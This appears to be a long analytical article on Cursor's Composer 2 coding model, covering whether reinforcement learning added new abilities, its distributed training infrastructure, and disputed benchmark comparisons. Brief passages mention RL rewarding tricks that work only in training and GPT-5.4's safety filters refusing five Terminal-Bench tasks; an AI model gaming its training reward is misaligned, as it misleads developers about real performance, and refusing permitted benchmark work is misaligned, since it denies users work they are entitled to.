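| After RL | 25% | 50% | 50% |

This model has not learned to solve any new tasks and can no longer solve one of its two tasks. Its average and best-of-16 scores have still gone up, and the loss appears only in the last column. Cursor's result is therefore compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, unless Cursor used a K in the hundreds.

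Their experiments are also limited as evidence about Composer 2, because they used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on problems that a model answers in a single response. The researchers suggested that RL might produce new abilities when a model interacts with an environment over many turns, and one later paper supports that idea. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of interactions with a search tool, and found that RL extended what agents could solve on tasks that required combining several steps.

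RL has had mixed results on problems that a model answers in a single response. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but the model became unable to solve a growing number of others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found this loss of ability and argues that ordinary RL needs an extra mechanism to protect correct but rare solutions.

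*Ring-Zero* (2026) used a trillion-parameter model, which is closer to Composer 2 in scale. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, so RL seems to have extended the model's range first and sharpened it afterward. Cassano proposed the opposite order as a personal theory, with quick gains from sharpening at first and new patterns of reasoning only after much more computation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supports the skeptical view, reporting that RL on arithmetic changed which answers a model gave but not how the model represented its errors internally.

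RL can make a model much better at long tasks just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job in 0.6 percent of its attempts, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is only 9 percent. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent, the model finishes 37 percent of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts almost always succeeds. Real agents can undo some of their mistakes, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect.

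Mehta and colleagues found something like this when they trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL alone on 1,700 tasks. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing codebases, rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent. Before the training, the median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. Failed attempts typically dropped a requirement, tested only the cases the model had thought of, broke working code, or relied on an unchecked assumption. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model avoided these mistakes, and its median attempt took 98 steps, down from 150. Mehta and colleagues concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming.

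Their model, tasks and reward differed from Cursor's, but their findings are probably the best available guide to what RL did for Composer 2. To show that RL did more, Cursor would have to run the version from just before RL hundreds of times on each task that Composer 2 can solve, and find tasks that the earlier version never solves. This would take a lot of compute because each rollout can involve hundreds of actions, and Cursor has not published such an experiment.

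## How do you run reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model?

Cursor divided the job among four separate services, which train the model, generate its rollouts, host the computers it works on, and test new versions. Training and rollouts run at the same time in different parts of the world. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the copies of the model consistent, because small differences between them can make RL fail.

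### Why the services are separate

Pretraining needs only a trainer and a store of text. RL also needs a way to run the model and environments for it to act in, and these three jobs suit different hardware. The trainer's GPUs exchange data constantly, so they have to be in one cluster with very fast connections. Generating rollouts takes only small groups of connected GPUs, and the groups can be far apart. The environments mostly need ordinary CPUs. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the main run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four.

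Cassano said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that very large single clusters are hard to find. Cursor could use a smaller one by moving the rollouts elsewhere. It could also borrow the GPUs that served Composer 1.5 when few customers were using them. The separation also limited the damage from failures, and training continued through many partial or complete outages of the other services.

Fireworks AI ran the inference, while Cursor ran the trainer and the environments, so Cursor must have had its own copy of the weights. Moonshot's statement about the license had left unclear whether it did.

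### One rollout from start to finish

A rollout for the dark mode task would go through the services like this:

1. The trainer requests an environment, and Cursor's computing platform, Anyrun, starts a virtual machine containing the codebase.
2. Fireworks' inference engine runs the model, and the virtual machine carries out most of its tool calls, often for dozens of turns.
3. Cursor scores the finished code and saves the scored rollouts, labeled with the model version, so that a crash does not waste them.
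4. The trainer runs the same tokens through its own copy of the model and updates the parameters.
5. Cursor sends the changed weights to Fireworks, whose engines load them for further rollouts.

When Cursor wants to test a version of the model, the evaluation service gets its own GPUs and runs a fixed copy of the Cursor app and backend, so changes in the score come from the model rather than from software updates.

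### Training while rollouts are still running

The simplest method is to generate a batch of rollouts, stop to train on them, and repeat. Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said this leaves half the capacity idle. In asynchronous training, the inference engine keeps generating rollouts while the trainer processes finished ones.

The disadvantage is that rollouts become stale. The update rule assumes that the model being trained also produced the rollouts, but an older version may have produced them. If a rollout takes 40 minutes and a training step takes 10, the trainer is four versions ahead by the time the rollout ends.

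Cursor reduced this gap by updating the inference engine in the middle of rollouts. The engine pauses, loads the new weights, and continues from the same token. If each update arrived immediately, the example would look like this:

| Part of the rollout | Versions behind at the end, without mid-rollout updates | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0–10 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes 10–20 | 4 | 3 |
| Minutes 20–30 | 4 | 2 |
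| Minutes 30–40 | 4 | 1 |

The average falls from 4 to 2.5. The technique comes from *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 128 GPUs. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with the alternating method, mainly because the GPUs spent less time underused. Making more updates per batch of rollouts could speed up the alternating method, but training was stable only up to 32 updates and diverged at 64.

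*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that this kind of continuous training also raised the performance that a model eventually approached. Allowing a lag of eight updates worked as well as four. Cursor has not published its own limit, and its rollouts are much longer than answers to mathematics problems.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Mid-rollout updates help only if the new weights arrive quickly. The full model is about a terabyte, and Cursor's trainer finished a step every 5 to 15 minutes. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the next version could be ready before the previous one had arrived. Sending 20 gigabytes over the same connection takes 16 seconds.

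Cursor therefore sent only the changes to the model's weights. Each part of the training cluster kept a copy of its last upload, compared it with the new weights, and uploaded a compressed file of the differences to shared cloud storage. Fireworks' clusters in the US and Europe downloaded these files and rebuilt the model independently, without a direct connection to the trainer.

Reported sizes for the files differ, but all are small enough to be practical. Cursor put the size at "a handful of gigabytes", while Dzhulgakov said the difference might be a twentieth the size of the full model, or about 50 gigabytes. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average of 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes) for a sample setup.

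It may seem odd that the files are so small, since Cursor trained all the parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that rounding hides most of the changes. The trainer keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of each weight, but the model usually runs on a rounded version, often in a 16-bit format called BF16. To change the rounded version in one step, an update has to be larger than roughly

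|w| / 256,

where w is the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical RL update is around 0.000003, some 26 times smaller. The master copy records it, but the rounded weight changes only after many such updates have added up. In experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and Fireworks observed more than 98 percent in its own work.

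The method gives every cluster exactly the same rounded weights as the trainer. According to Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*, checksums verify each reconstruction, and a cluster can recover after an error from full copies made at regular intervals, such as every 25 steps. Dzhulgakov said the transfer usually took less than a minute and the inference engine paused for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

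### Why two copies of the model choose different experts

Even with identical weights, the trainer and the inference engine can calculate different probabilities for the same token because they add numbers in different orders. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

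These differences are normally harmless, but a mixture-of-experts model can magnify them. In each layer, Kimi K2.5's router picks eight experts for each token. If experts 7 and 9 are almost tied for the last spot, a difference in the fifth decimal place could make the inference engine choose expert 7 and the trainer choose expert 9. The trainer would then adjust expert 9 for a token that expert 9 had no part in producing.

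*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 10 percent of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. In one experiment, ordinary GRPO training collapsed after 120 steps.

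Their solution, which Cursor adopted, is router replay. The inference engine records the experts it chose, and the trainer uses those experts instead of choosing again. The router in the trainer still calculates a score sᵢ for each recorded expert, which determines how much that expert contributes:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum covers only the recorded experts. The choice is fixed, but the scores can still change, so the router continues to learn.

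Replay halved the divergence between the two programs' probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 that Ma and colleagues measured for a model without experts. It slowed training by 3.45 percent. The alternative is to make both programs add numbers in exactly the same order, which Dzhulgakov said could make the system two or three times slower. However, replay requires the engine to return 480 expert IDs for every token, because K2.5 has 60 layers with experts.

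Replay also helps with staleness. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that it removes routing differences caused by older weights as well as those caused by rounding. But *PR2* (2026) points out that the recorded choices can themselves become out of date, because the router keeps changing during training.

Cursor added a filter that may help. If a recorded expert's score in the trainer is implausibly low, the trainer replaces that expert with one of the router's own candidates. Cursor reported that this reduced the mismatch in the worst 1 percent of cases, but did not publish the threshold or the size of the improvement.

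### Calculating with four-bit numbers

Computers can calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits, but they have to round more. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a four-bit format that the company's recent chips process four to six times as fast as BF16. Its four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Most numbers in a model are much smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. The format therefore divides each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale before rounding, then multiplies by the scale afterward. If the largest number in a block is 0.048, a scale of 0.008 turns it into 6, the top of the range. Four of the numbers might look like this:

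| Original | Divided by 0.008 | Rounded to four bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 6 | 6 | 0.048 |
| −0.030 | −3.75 | −4 | −0.032 |
| 0.012 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.007 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.008 |

The restored numbers are close to the originals, and the hardware needs to store only four bits for each number plus the shared scale.

To save space, the format also rounds the block's scale, to eight bits. Eight bits cannot cover a very wide range, so NVIDIA added a precise 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers, and here it contains the model's intermediate results for many tokens. The largest number in the tensor determines its scale, so one token can affect how the computer rounds all the others.

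Suppose the same block also contains 0.020. If the largest number in the tensor is 100, the block's scale rounds to about 0.00814, and 0.020 becomes 0.016. If another token raises that maximum to 150, the scale rounds to about 0.00785, and 0.020 becomes 0.024, even though the original numbers in the block haven't changed.

Cursor found that, in RL, this made the results for a token depend on which other tokens were in the same batch, and the loss of precision made training diverge. The scale also leaked information from later tokens to earlier ones. During a rollout, the model writes each token before the later ones exist, but the trainer processes the finished text all at once. A large number in a later token could therefore change the trainer's calculation for an earlier one, which biased the updates.

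Cursor solved both problems by giving each token its own 32-bit scale. The scale depends only on that token's numbers, so neither the rest of the batch nor later tokens affect it. The extra scales made the calculation somewhat slower.

NVIDIA had pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with one scale per tensor, so the format can work. But pretraining does not have to reproduce the probabilities of a separate inference engine. Cursor has not published results from its failed runs, but you can confirm with simple arithmetic that a shared scale lets one token affect another.

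Cursor used four-bit numbers only in the forward pass (the calculation from input to output) of the expert layers, where the trainer had to match Fireworks' fast inference. For the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters and runs only in the trainer, Cursor used MXFP8, a slower but more precise eight-bit format. When Cursor used a fast approximation for the division that converts numbers to four bits, training diverged after roughly a hundred steps.

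### A separate computer for each rollout

An agent that can run commands could damage the machine it works on, so each rollout gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the others. Each virtual machine includes a full development environment, with a browser and a graphical desktop. Cassano said that ordinary containers, a lighter form of isolation, did not work very well. A task that changes a database, for example, needs a running database to test the result.

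Each Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 machines per second and manage hundreds of thousands. Cassano's example was a request for 100,000 machines at once, which one cluster would take a little over three minutes to start at that rate. Anyrun can also copy a running machine, including its memory, so Cursor can save a long rollout partway through and resume it after a failure.

All internet traffic from these machines passes through a service called Anygress, which applies rules to each request and removes sensitive data from its headers. It intercepts the traffic without special settings inside the machine, so the environment still looks like a normal computer. Cursor has not published the rules, so it is unclear which websites the model could reach.

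Some tools, such as semantic search, which finds code by meaning, depend on systems outside the virtual machine. Cursor runs a separate copy of its real backend for these tools. If it had used a simple text search during training instead, the model could have learned to write queries that worked poorly in the product. Cassano said that some tools are hard to describe fully in a prompt, and that training teaches the model to use them well without a full description.

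Cursor deliberately makes training differ from the product in a few ways. It sometimes checks tool inputs more strictly, to encourage precision, and it removes certain tools from some environments. Cursor has not compared Composer 2 with a version trained in a generic harness, so the size of the benefit from training in the product's harness is unknown. The main reason to expect a benefit is that RL rewards whatever works in training, including tricks that would fail on a customer's computer.

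### What an outside team could reproduce

A well-funded team could reproduce much of the method. Piché and colleagues released their code for asynchronous training, Ma and colleagues described router replay in detail, and Miahi and Belilovsky give an algorithm for sending only the changed weights. Cursor has explained its four-bit format and released code for the underlying matrix calculations. It later released the program that now trains Composer's expert layers. Sul, Brown and colleagues report in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that this program is 1.41 times as fast as what it replaced when run in Cursor's full training system. The program is designed for racks of 72 connected GPUs, which few outside teams have.

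The environments would be harder to copy. Cassano said Cursor bought none from outside vendors. He pointed to GitHub as a large source of working codebases and said a model can install the software each one needs. But Anyrun and Cursor's backend are private, so an outside team would have to build its own product or use someone else's harness.

Nobody could reproduce Composer 2 from what Cursor has published. The technical report omits the training data, the full set of RL tasks, the reward details, the number of GPUs and the total compute. Cassano said Cursor had "tens of thousands of GPUs", and Sul wrote in *1.5x faster MoE training with custom MXFP8 kernels* that Cursor's largest internal models could take weeks to train on that many. Neither said how many GPUs Composer 2 used or for how long, so outsiders cannot calculate what its training cost.

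## How well did Composer 2 score, and what do the benchmarks show?

In Cursor's own tests, Composer 2 came close to the best coding models of March 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat it on all three benchmarks Cursor published. Composer 2 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the widely repeated claim that it beat Opus 4.6 depends on which scores you compare. In an independent test published in May, Composer 2 did well on command-line tasks and badly on hard software issues.

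### CursorBench

Cursor announced its private benchmark on 11 March 2026, eight days before it released Composer 2, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). Cursor collects the tasks with Cursor Blame, which traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Each task pairs a real request from a Cursor engineer with a known solution. Naman Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor uses AI agents to grade the answers because a short request can have several good solutions.

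In one example from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an engineer has a program that tries a scoring job up to three times. The engineer complains that the program reported "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer points the agent to 35 lines of code and a folder of logs, and asks it to fix the problem.

Those 35 lines contain no obvious mistake. The cause is in esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form that more systems can run. The engineer's code contains a `using` declaration, which automatically closes a resource when the program leaves a block of code. Older JavaScript has no such feature, so esbuild replaces it with ordinary code that stores any error in a variable and throws the error again at the end of the block. In version 0.20.2, esbuild did not reset that variable between passes through a loop. The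 bug then unfolds like this:

1. The first attempt fails, and the generated code stores the error.
2. The second attempt succeeds, but the old error is still in the variable.
3. At the end of the second attempt, the generated code finds the old error and throws it again, so the program counts the attempt as a failure.
4. The same thing happens on the third attempt, and the program gives up.

To find this, an agent has to notice that the logs contradict the error message and then suspect a tool the engineer never mentioned. The logs also contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent.

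Some requests are even shorter. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one containing only a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when a program failed) and the word "fix".

CursorBench tasks have a median prompt length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. SiliconANGLE reported an average of 352 lines across eight files, so a few very large tasks must raise the average well above the median. Jain concedes that line count is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the retry-loop bug, for example, the hard part is finding the cause.

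### SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0

SWE-bench Multilingual contains 300 real issues from 42 public code repositories in nine programming languages. Kabir Khandpur developed it with the team behind SWE-bench, whose original tasks were all in Python. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

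In a typical task from Redis, a widely used database, the issue text is about 140 words long. The original developers' fix changed 14 lines in one file. A solution must make one failing test pass and keep 13 others passing. Cursor gave its agents the issue text with a short request to solve it and no instructions about testing.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 handmade tasks, which come from fields such as scientific computing, security and system administration. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, tests and a reference solution. In one task that Vals AI quotes, the agent has to use the command line to train a fastText model, a small program that sorts text into categories. The tests check the result, so the agent can choose its own method.

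### The scores in March 2026

The table combines Cursor's results with the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their own models, where those differ. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 66.5 (OpenAI: 75.1) | 63.9 |
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 (Anthropic: 77.8) | 58.0 (Anthropic: 65.4) | 58.2 |
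| Composer 1.5 | 65.9 | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Composer 1 | 56.9 | 40.0 | 38.0 |

Almost all the main figures come from Cursor's own harness. The exception is Opus 4.6's score of 58.0, which comes from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard. For that score, the model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The clearest result is the improvement over earlier Composer models, because Cursor tested all three models in the same way. Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher on CursorBench, 13.8 higher on Terminal-Bench and 7.8 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Composer 1.5, which was only about six weeks old.

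Cursor made a small arithmetic error when it described this progress. The technical report calls the CursorBench result a 37 percent relative improvement over Composer 1.5, and Rush repeated the figure in the accompanying post. The report's own table gives

(61.3 − 44.2) / 44.2 ≈ 0.387,

or 39 percent. The mistake makes Composer 2 look slightly worse, so it was probably left over from an earlier draft. The report is also inconsistent about what a percentage means. Its "7.8% improvement" on SWE-bench Multilingual is a difference in points, and the relative improvement there is about 12 percent.

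### Did Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6?

VentureBeat said in its headline that Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6. Cursor's launch chart for Terminal-Bench supported this, with 61.7 for Composer 2 and 58.0 for Opus 4.6. But higher scores for Opus 4.6 were already available. Dubach lists 65.4 percent from Opus 4.6's launch in February, and TechInformed found an entry of 62.9 percent with the Terminus 2 harness on the official leaderboard.

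| Test of Opus 4.6 | Composer 2 | Opus 4.6 | Difference for Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 61.3 | 58.2 | +3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, in Claude Code | 61.7 | 58.0 | +3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, in Terminus 2 | 61.7 | 62.9 | −1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, reported by Anthropic | 61.7 | 65.4 | −3.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, in Cursor | 73.7 | 75.8 | −2.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, reported by Anthropic | 73.7 | 77.8 | −4.1 |

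Cursor tried to be fair to its rivals. According to a footnote in the launch post, it averaged five runs for each model on Terminal-Bench, and for other companies' models it used the higher of the official leaderboard score and its own measurement. But it chose Claude Code as the harness for Anthropic's models, which excluded the higher Terminus 2 entry and put Composer 2 ahead. Claude Code was a reasonable choice, since it's the product that Anthropic's customers use.

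Even that lead is small. On 89 tasks, 3.7 points is a little more than three tasks. The leaderboard gives the Terminus 2 score a margin of error of 2.7 points. If the scores for Composer 2 and Claude Code have similar, independent margins, the margin for the difference between them is about

√(2.7² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.8 points,

slightly more than the lead itself.

Faulty tasks also seem to have lowered Opus 4.6's score. In May, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the agents it retested improved, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 percent. If its starting score was 58.0, its new score would be about 65 or 70, depending on whether the gain is relative or in points. That is a good reason not to rely on the 58.0, but the new score can't simply replace it in the table because Composer 2 might have improved too.

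In the two fairest comparisons, both models used Cursor's harness. Opus 4.6 scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2 scored higher on CursorBench. These tests still somewhat favored Composer 2, because Cursor had trained it in that harness, but a Cursor customer choosing between the models would have used both in that harness too. Overall, the evidence suggests that Composer 2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which is close to the claim in Cursor's technical report that it was "competitive with" the strongest models.

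### GPT-5.4's refused tasks

GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench by 4.8 points in Cursor's harness. Its true lead was probably larger, because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks and Cursor scored each of those as zero. Terminal-Bench includes security tasks, which are the most likely to trigger such filters.

Five tasks out of 89 are worth at most

5 / 89 ≈ 5.6 points.

Without the refusals, GPT-5.4 would score between 66.5, if it failed all five tasks, and 72.1, if it solved them in every run. If it solved them at the same rate as the other 84, it would score about 70.5 (66.5 × 89 / 84). The effect would be smaller if the filters refused these tasks in only some of the runs.

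The refusals therefore can't explain the whole gap between Cursor's measurement and the 75.1 that OpenAI reported. At least three points must come from something else, most likely the harness. Refusals can't explain the whole gap for GPT-5.3 Codex either. That OpenAI coding model scored 64.8 in Cursor's test and 77.3 in OpenAI's, and its three refused tasks account for at most 3.4 points of the 12.5-point difference.

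Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on the purpose of the test. A customer whose request is refused gets no working code, so zero is a fair score for the product but a poor measure of what the model can do. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later removed two tasks from a newer version because of refusals.

The harness can matter even more than the refusals. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* includes an April leaderboard snapshot in which GPT-5.4 scored 81.8 percent with a third-party agent called ForgeCode, 15 points above its score in Cursor's harness. That difference is much larger than the gap between Composer 2 and either of its main rivals. A Terminal-Bench score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Cursor offered Composer 2 only in its own products, so nobody could test whether a different harness would have improved its score too.

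### Cursor's case against public benchmarks

Cursor argues that public benchmarks have become a poor guide to how useful a model is. Its technical report gives four reasons:

- **The tasks are unlike everyday work.** SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position.
- **The prompts are too detailed.** Developers usually leave much unsaid, so a benchmark with long, exact instructions does not test whether a model can work out what they want.
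- **Models may have seen the answers.** Public benchmarks use public code, which developers also use as training data.
- **The scores cover only correctness.** Customers also care about readable code, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session.

Good evidence supports most of this. Khandpur acknowledges that the selection process for SWE-bench Multilingual favors small changes, because the problems were chosen to be well defined, with unambiguous tests. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cursor's competitor Cognition, makes the same complaint about prompts. Cognition wrote task descriptions for its own benchmark that are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench.

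Memorized answers are a serious problem too. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions from memory and, according to Jain, that nearly 60 percent of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. Models could also have memorized solutions to SWE-bench Multilingual. Khandpur's breakdown by year shows that 284 of its 300 tasks date from 2024 or earlier, so most of the solutions had been public for more than a year when Cursor released Composer 2. Memorization could have inflated the scores of both Composer 2 and its rivals.

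A benchmark can also give strong and weaker models similar scores. Cursor points out that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 73.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent.

Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they replaced the first version of Terminal-Bench partly because some tasks had stopped working reliably, including one that depended on YouTube's constantly changing bot protection. The 28 tasks fixed in May 2026 show that version 2.0 still had many problems. In one database task, the instructions specified PostgreSQL but the tests checked for Spark SQL output, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

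### The objection to a private benchmark

Outsiders found and repaired many of Terminal-Bench's faults because they could read the tasks, but nobody outside Cursor can do this for CursorBench. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, includes CursorBench in its database but copies the scores from Cursor's leaderboard, so its figures are not an independent check. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* criticizes Cursor for using an internal quality-control tool for marketing.

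Composer 2 had advantages on this benchmark that its rivals lacked. Cursor trained it in the same harness, on tasks chosen to resemble what people do in Cursor. Rush wrote that Cursor used CursorBench "throughout training and evaluation". If a team repeatedly keeps the changes that raise its score on one test, the model becomes better suited to that test, even if it never trains on its tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI could not tune their models to CursorBench in this way.

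Two people involved with CursorBench also worked on Composer. Jain wrote the post introducing the benchmark, and Nate Schmidt maintains it, according to Anthropic. The technical report lists both as members of the Composer research team.

The source of the tasks may introduce another bias. Cursor Blame finds requests that led to committed code (code that an engineer accepted into the project), so it may miss requests on which every agent failed. If an earlier Composer model wrote some of the accepted code, the reference solutions could also resemble what Composer 2 would write.

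Cursor's claims about memorized answers are not quite consistent. In its technical report, Cursor says CursorBench avoids the problem "completely". Jain wrote more cautiously that many of the tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase and other controlled sources, which "reduces the risk". The risk is probably small for rival models, but for Composer 2 it depends on Cursor's training data, which Cursor has not published. Cursor used its internal codebase to measure progress during continued pretraining, which would have made little sense if the model had been training on the same code.

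Anthropic defends CursorBench by arguing that Cursor sells every major model and so has less reason than most companies to favor one. This is only partly convincing, because Cursor had a strong interest in showing that its own cheaper model was good enough, and Anthropic made the argument in an article promoting one of its own models. Cursor's published results are better evidence of good faith. Cursor reported in March that GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2, and by November its next model, Composer 2.5, ranked 73rd of 81 entries on Cursor's own leaderboard.

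Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings match customers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor measures that experience from live use of its product, using signals about the interaction and the quality of the output. Comparing benchmark rankings with live use is the right kind of check, but Cursor has published only a chart of the comparison.

CursorBench is most useful for comparing one Composer model with the next, or two outside companies' models with each other. It is much less reliable for deciding whether Composer 2 was better than Opus 4.6, because Composer 2's 3.1-point lead could easily come from its advantages on the test. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

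The score of 61.3 also measures only correctness, which leaves out much of what Cursor wanted a better benchmark to cover. Cursor has separate tests for code quality, ambiguous requests, following instructions, handling interruptions, and knowing when not to edit code, but it did not publish Composer 2's results on any of them.

### Independent tests

The most useful outside test of Composer 2 is Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which combines three sets of tasks. Two months after the model's release, *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Composer 2 a score of 48 on the index. According to Amplifying, the index has 358 tasks, each run three times.

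| Part of the index | What it tests | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2 | Command-line tasks | 64% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Questions about codebases | 69% |
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Hard software issues | 12% |

The Terminal-Bench result suggests that Cursor did not exaggerate its own figure of 61.7. The 12 percent score suggests that Composer 2 does much worse on harder issues than on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it scored 73.7 percent and the typical fix is ten lines long. Claude Opus 4.7 could already score about 47 percent on the same hard tasks at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis did not clearly count Composer among the leading coding models until Composer 2.5 matched that score.

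The comparison is a little unfair to Composer 2, because Opus 4.7 was newer. Artificial Analysis did not include Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in that announcement, so its results do not establish how Composer 2 compared with its rivals in March. They do cast doubt on Cursor's launch description of the model as "frontier-level", at least for the hardest work.

Developers' reports add little to the benchmark results. Much of the discussion on Cursor's forum was about disclosure, not the quality of the model's work. VentureBeat described X posts by developers leaving Cursor for Claude Code, who complained about pricing, lost context and the focus on the editor. Those complaints were about Cursor as a product, so they are not good evidence about Composer 2.

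### Where the leading models stand now

Composer 2's scores are far below what the best models achieved later in 2026. It solved 73.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, while Claude Fable 5.2 solved 96.6 percent in Anthropic's own test, according to LLMReference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led on 1 October with 87.6 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.3. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on that version.

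Terminal-Bench's maintainers have replaced it with harder versions because the leading scores had bunched together. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 percent on version 2.1 but only 33.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 new tasks. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models solved every time, and gave agents more time and computing resources. Snorkel AI's list shows a top score of 71.2 percent on version 4.1, by an agent called Copilot Fusion. Composer 2 scored less than ten points lower on version 2.0, which has much easier tasks.

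CursorBench has changed in a similar way. Composer 2's score comes from version 3, which began with editing, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and bug fixing. Cursor later added planning, code review and advanced tool use, and in version 4.0 it introduced longer problems. The best score on version 4.0 in mid-November was 60.4 percent, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), and Cursor has released a newer version. Composer 2's 61.3 percent from March is higher only because version 3 was easier.

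## How much of Composer 2 is Cursor's own work?

Composer 2 is the joint work of two companies. If its figures are right, Cursor did about three quarters of the computing, probably most of it for RL. This training made Kimi K2.5 much better at the kind of work people do in Cursor. But K2.5 could fix most of the issues in SWE-bench Multilingual before Cursor trained it further, and Cursor could not have released a comparable model in March 2026 without a strong base.

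The public argument began with Fynn's phrase "just Kimi K2.5 with RL." Lee Robinson replied that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute, as eWEEK reported, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The two descriptions differ mainly in emphasis, since a model can be "Kimi K2.5 with RL" even if the RL took most of the compute. Sawers (2026), in *With Composer 2, Cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing*, quotes a Hacker News commenter who objected only to the word "just", arguing that people underestimate how hard it is to get such results with RL.

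### What did "a 4× scale-up" mean?

Aman Sanger also gave a figure. Synopticon's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026) quotes him as describing Cursor's training as "continued pre-training and high-compute RL (a 4× scale-up)." This could mean several things:

- The finished model took four times as much compute as the base. Cursor then added three parts to Moonshot's one, which gives the base Robinson's 25 percent.
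- Cursor added four times the base's compute, so the base's share is 20 percent.
- Cursor ran four times as much RL as it had for an earlier model, in which case the remark has nothing to do with the base.

VentureBeat took it as a fourfold increase in training compute but did not say compared with what. The first reading fits Robinson's figure best. The last is also plausible, because *Introducing Composer 1.5* had described that model's RL in a similar way, as scaled "20x further". Sanger's remark therefore only weakly supports Robinson's claim.

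### Estimating the compute

A standard rule gives the approximate compute for training a model:

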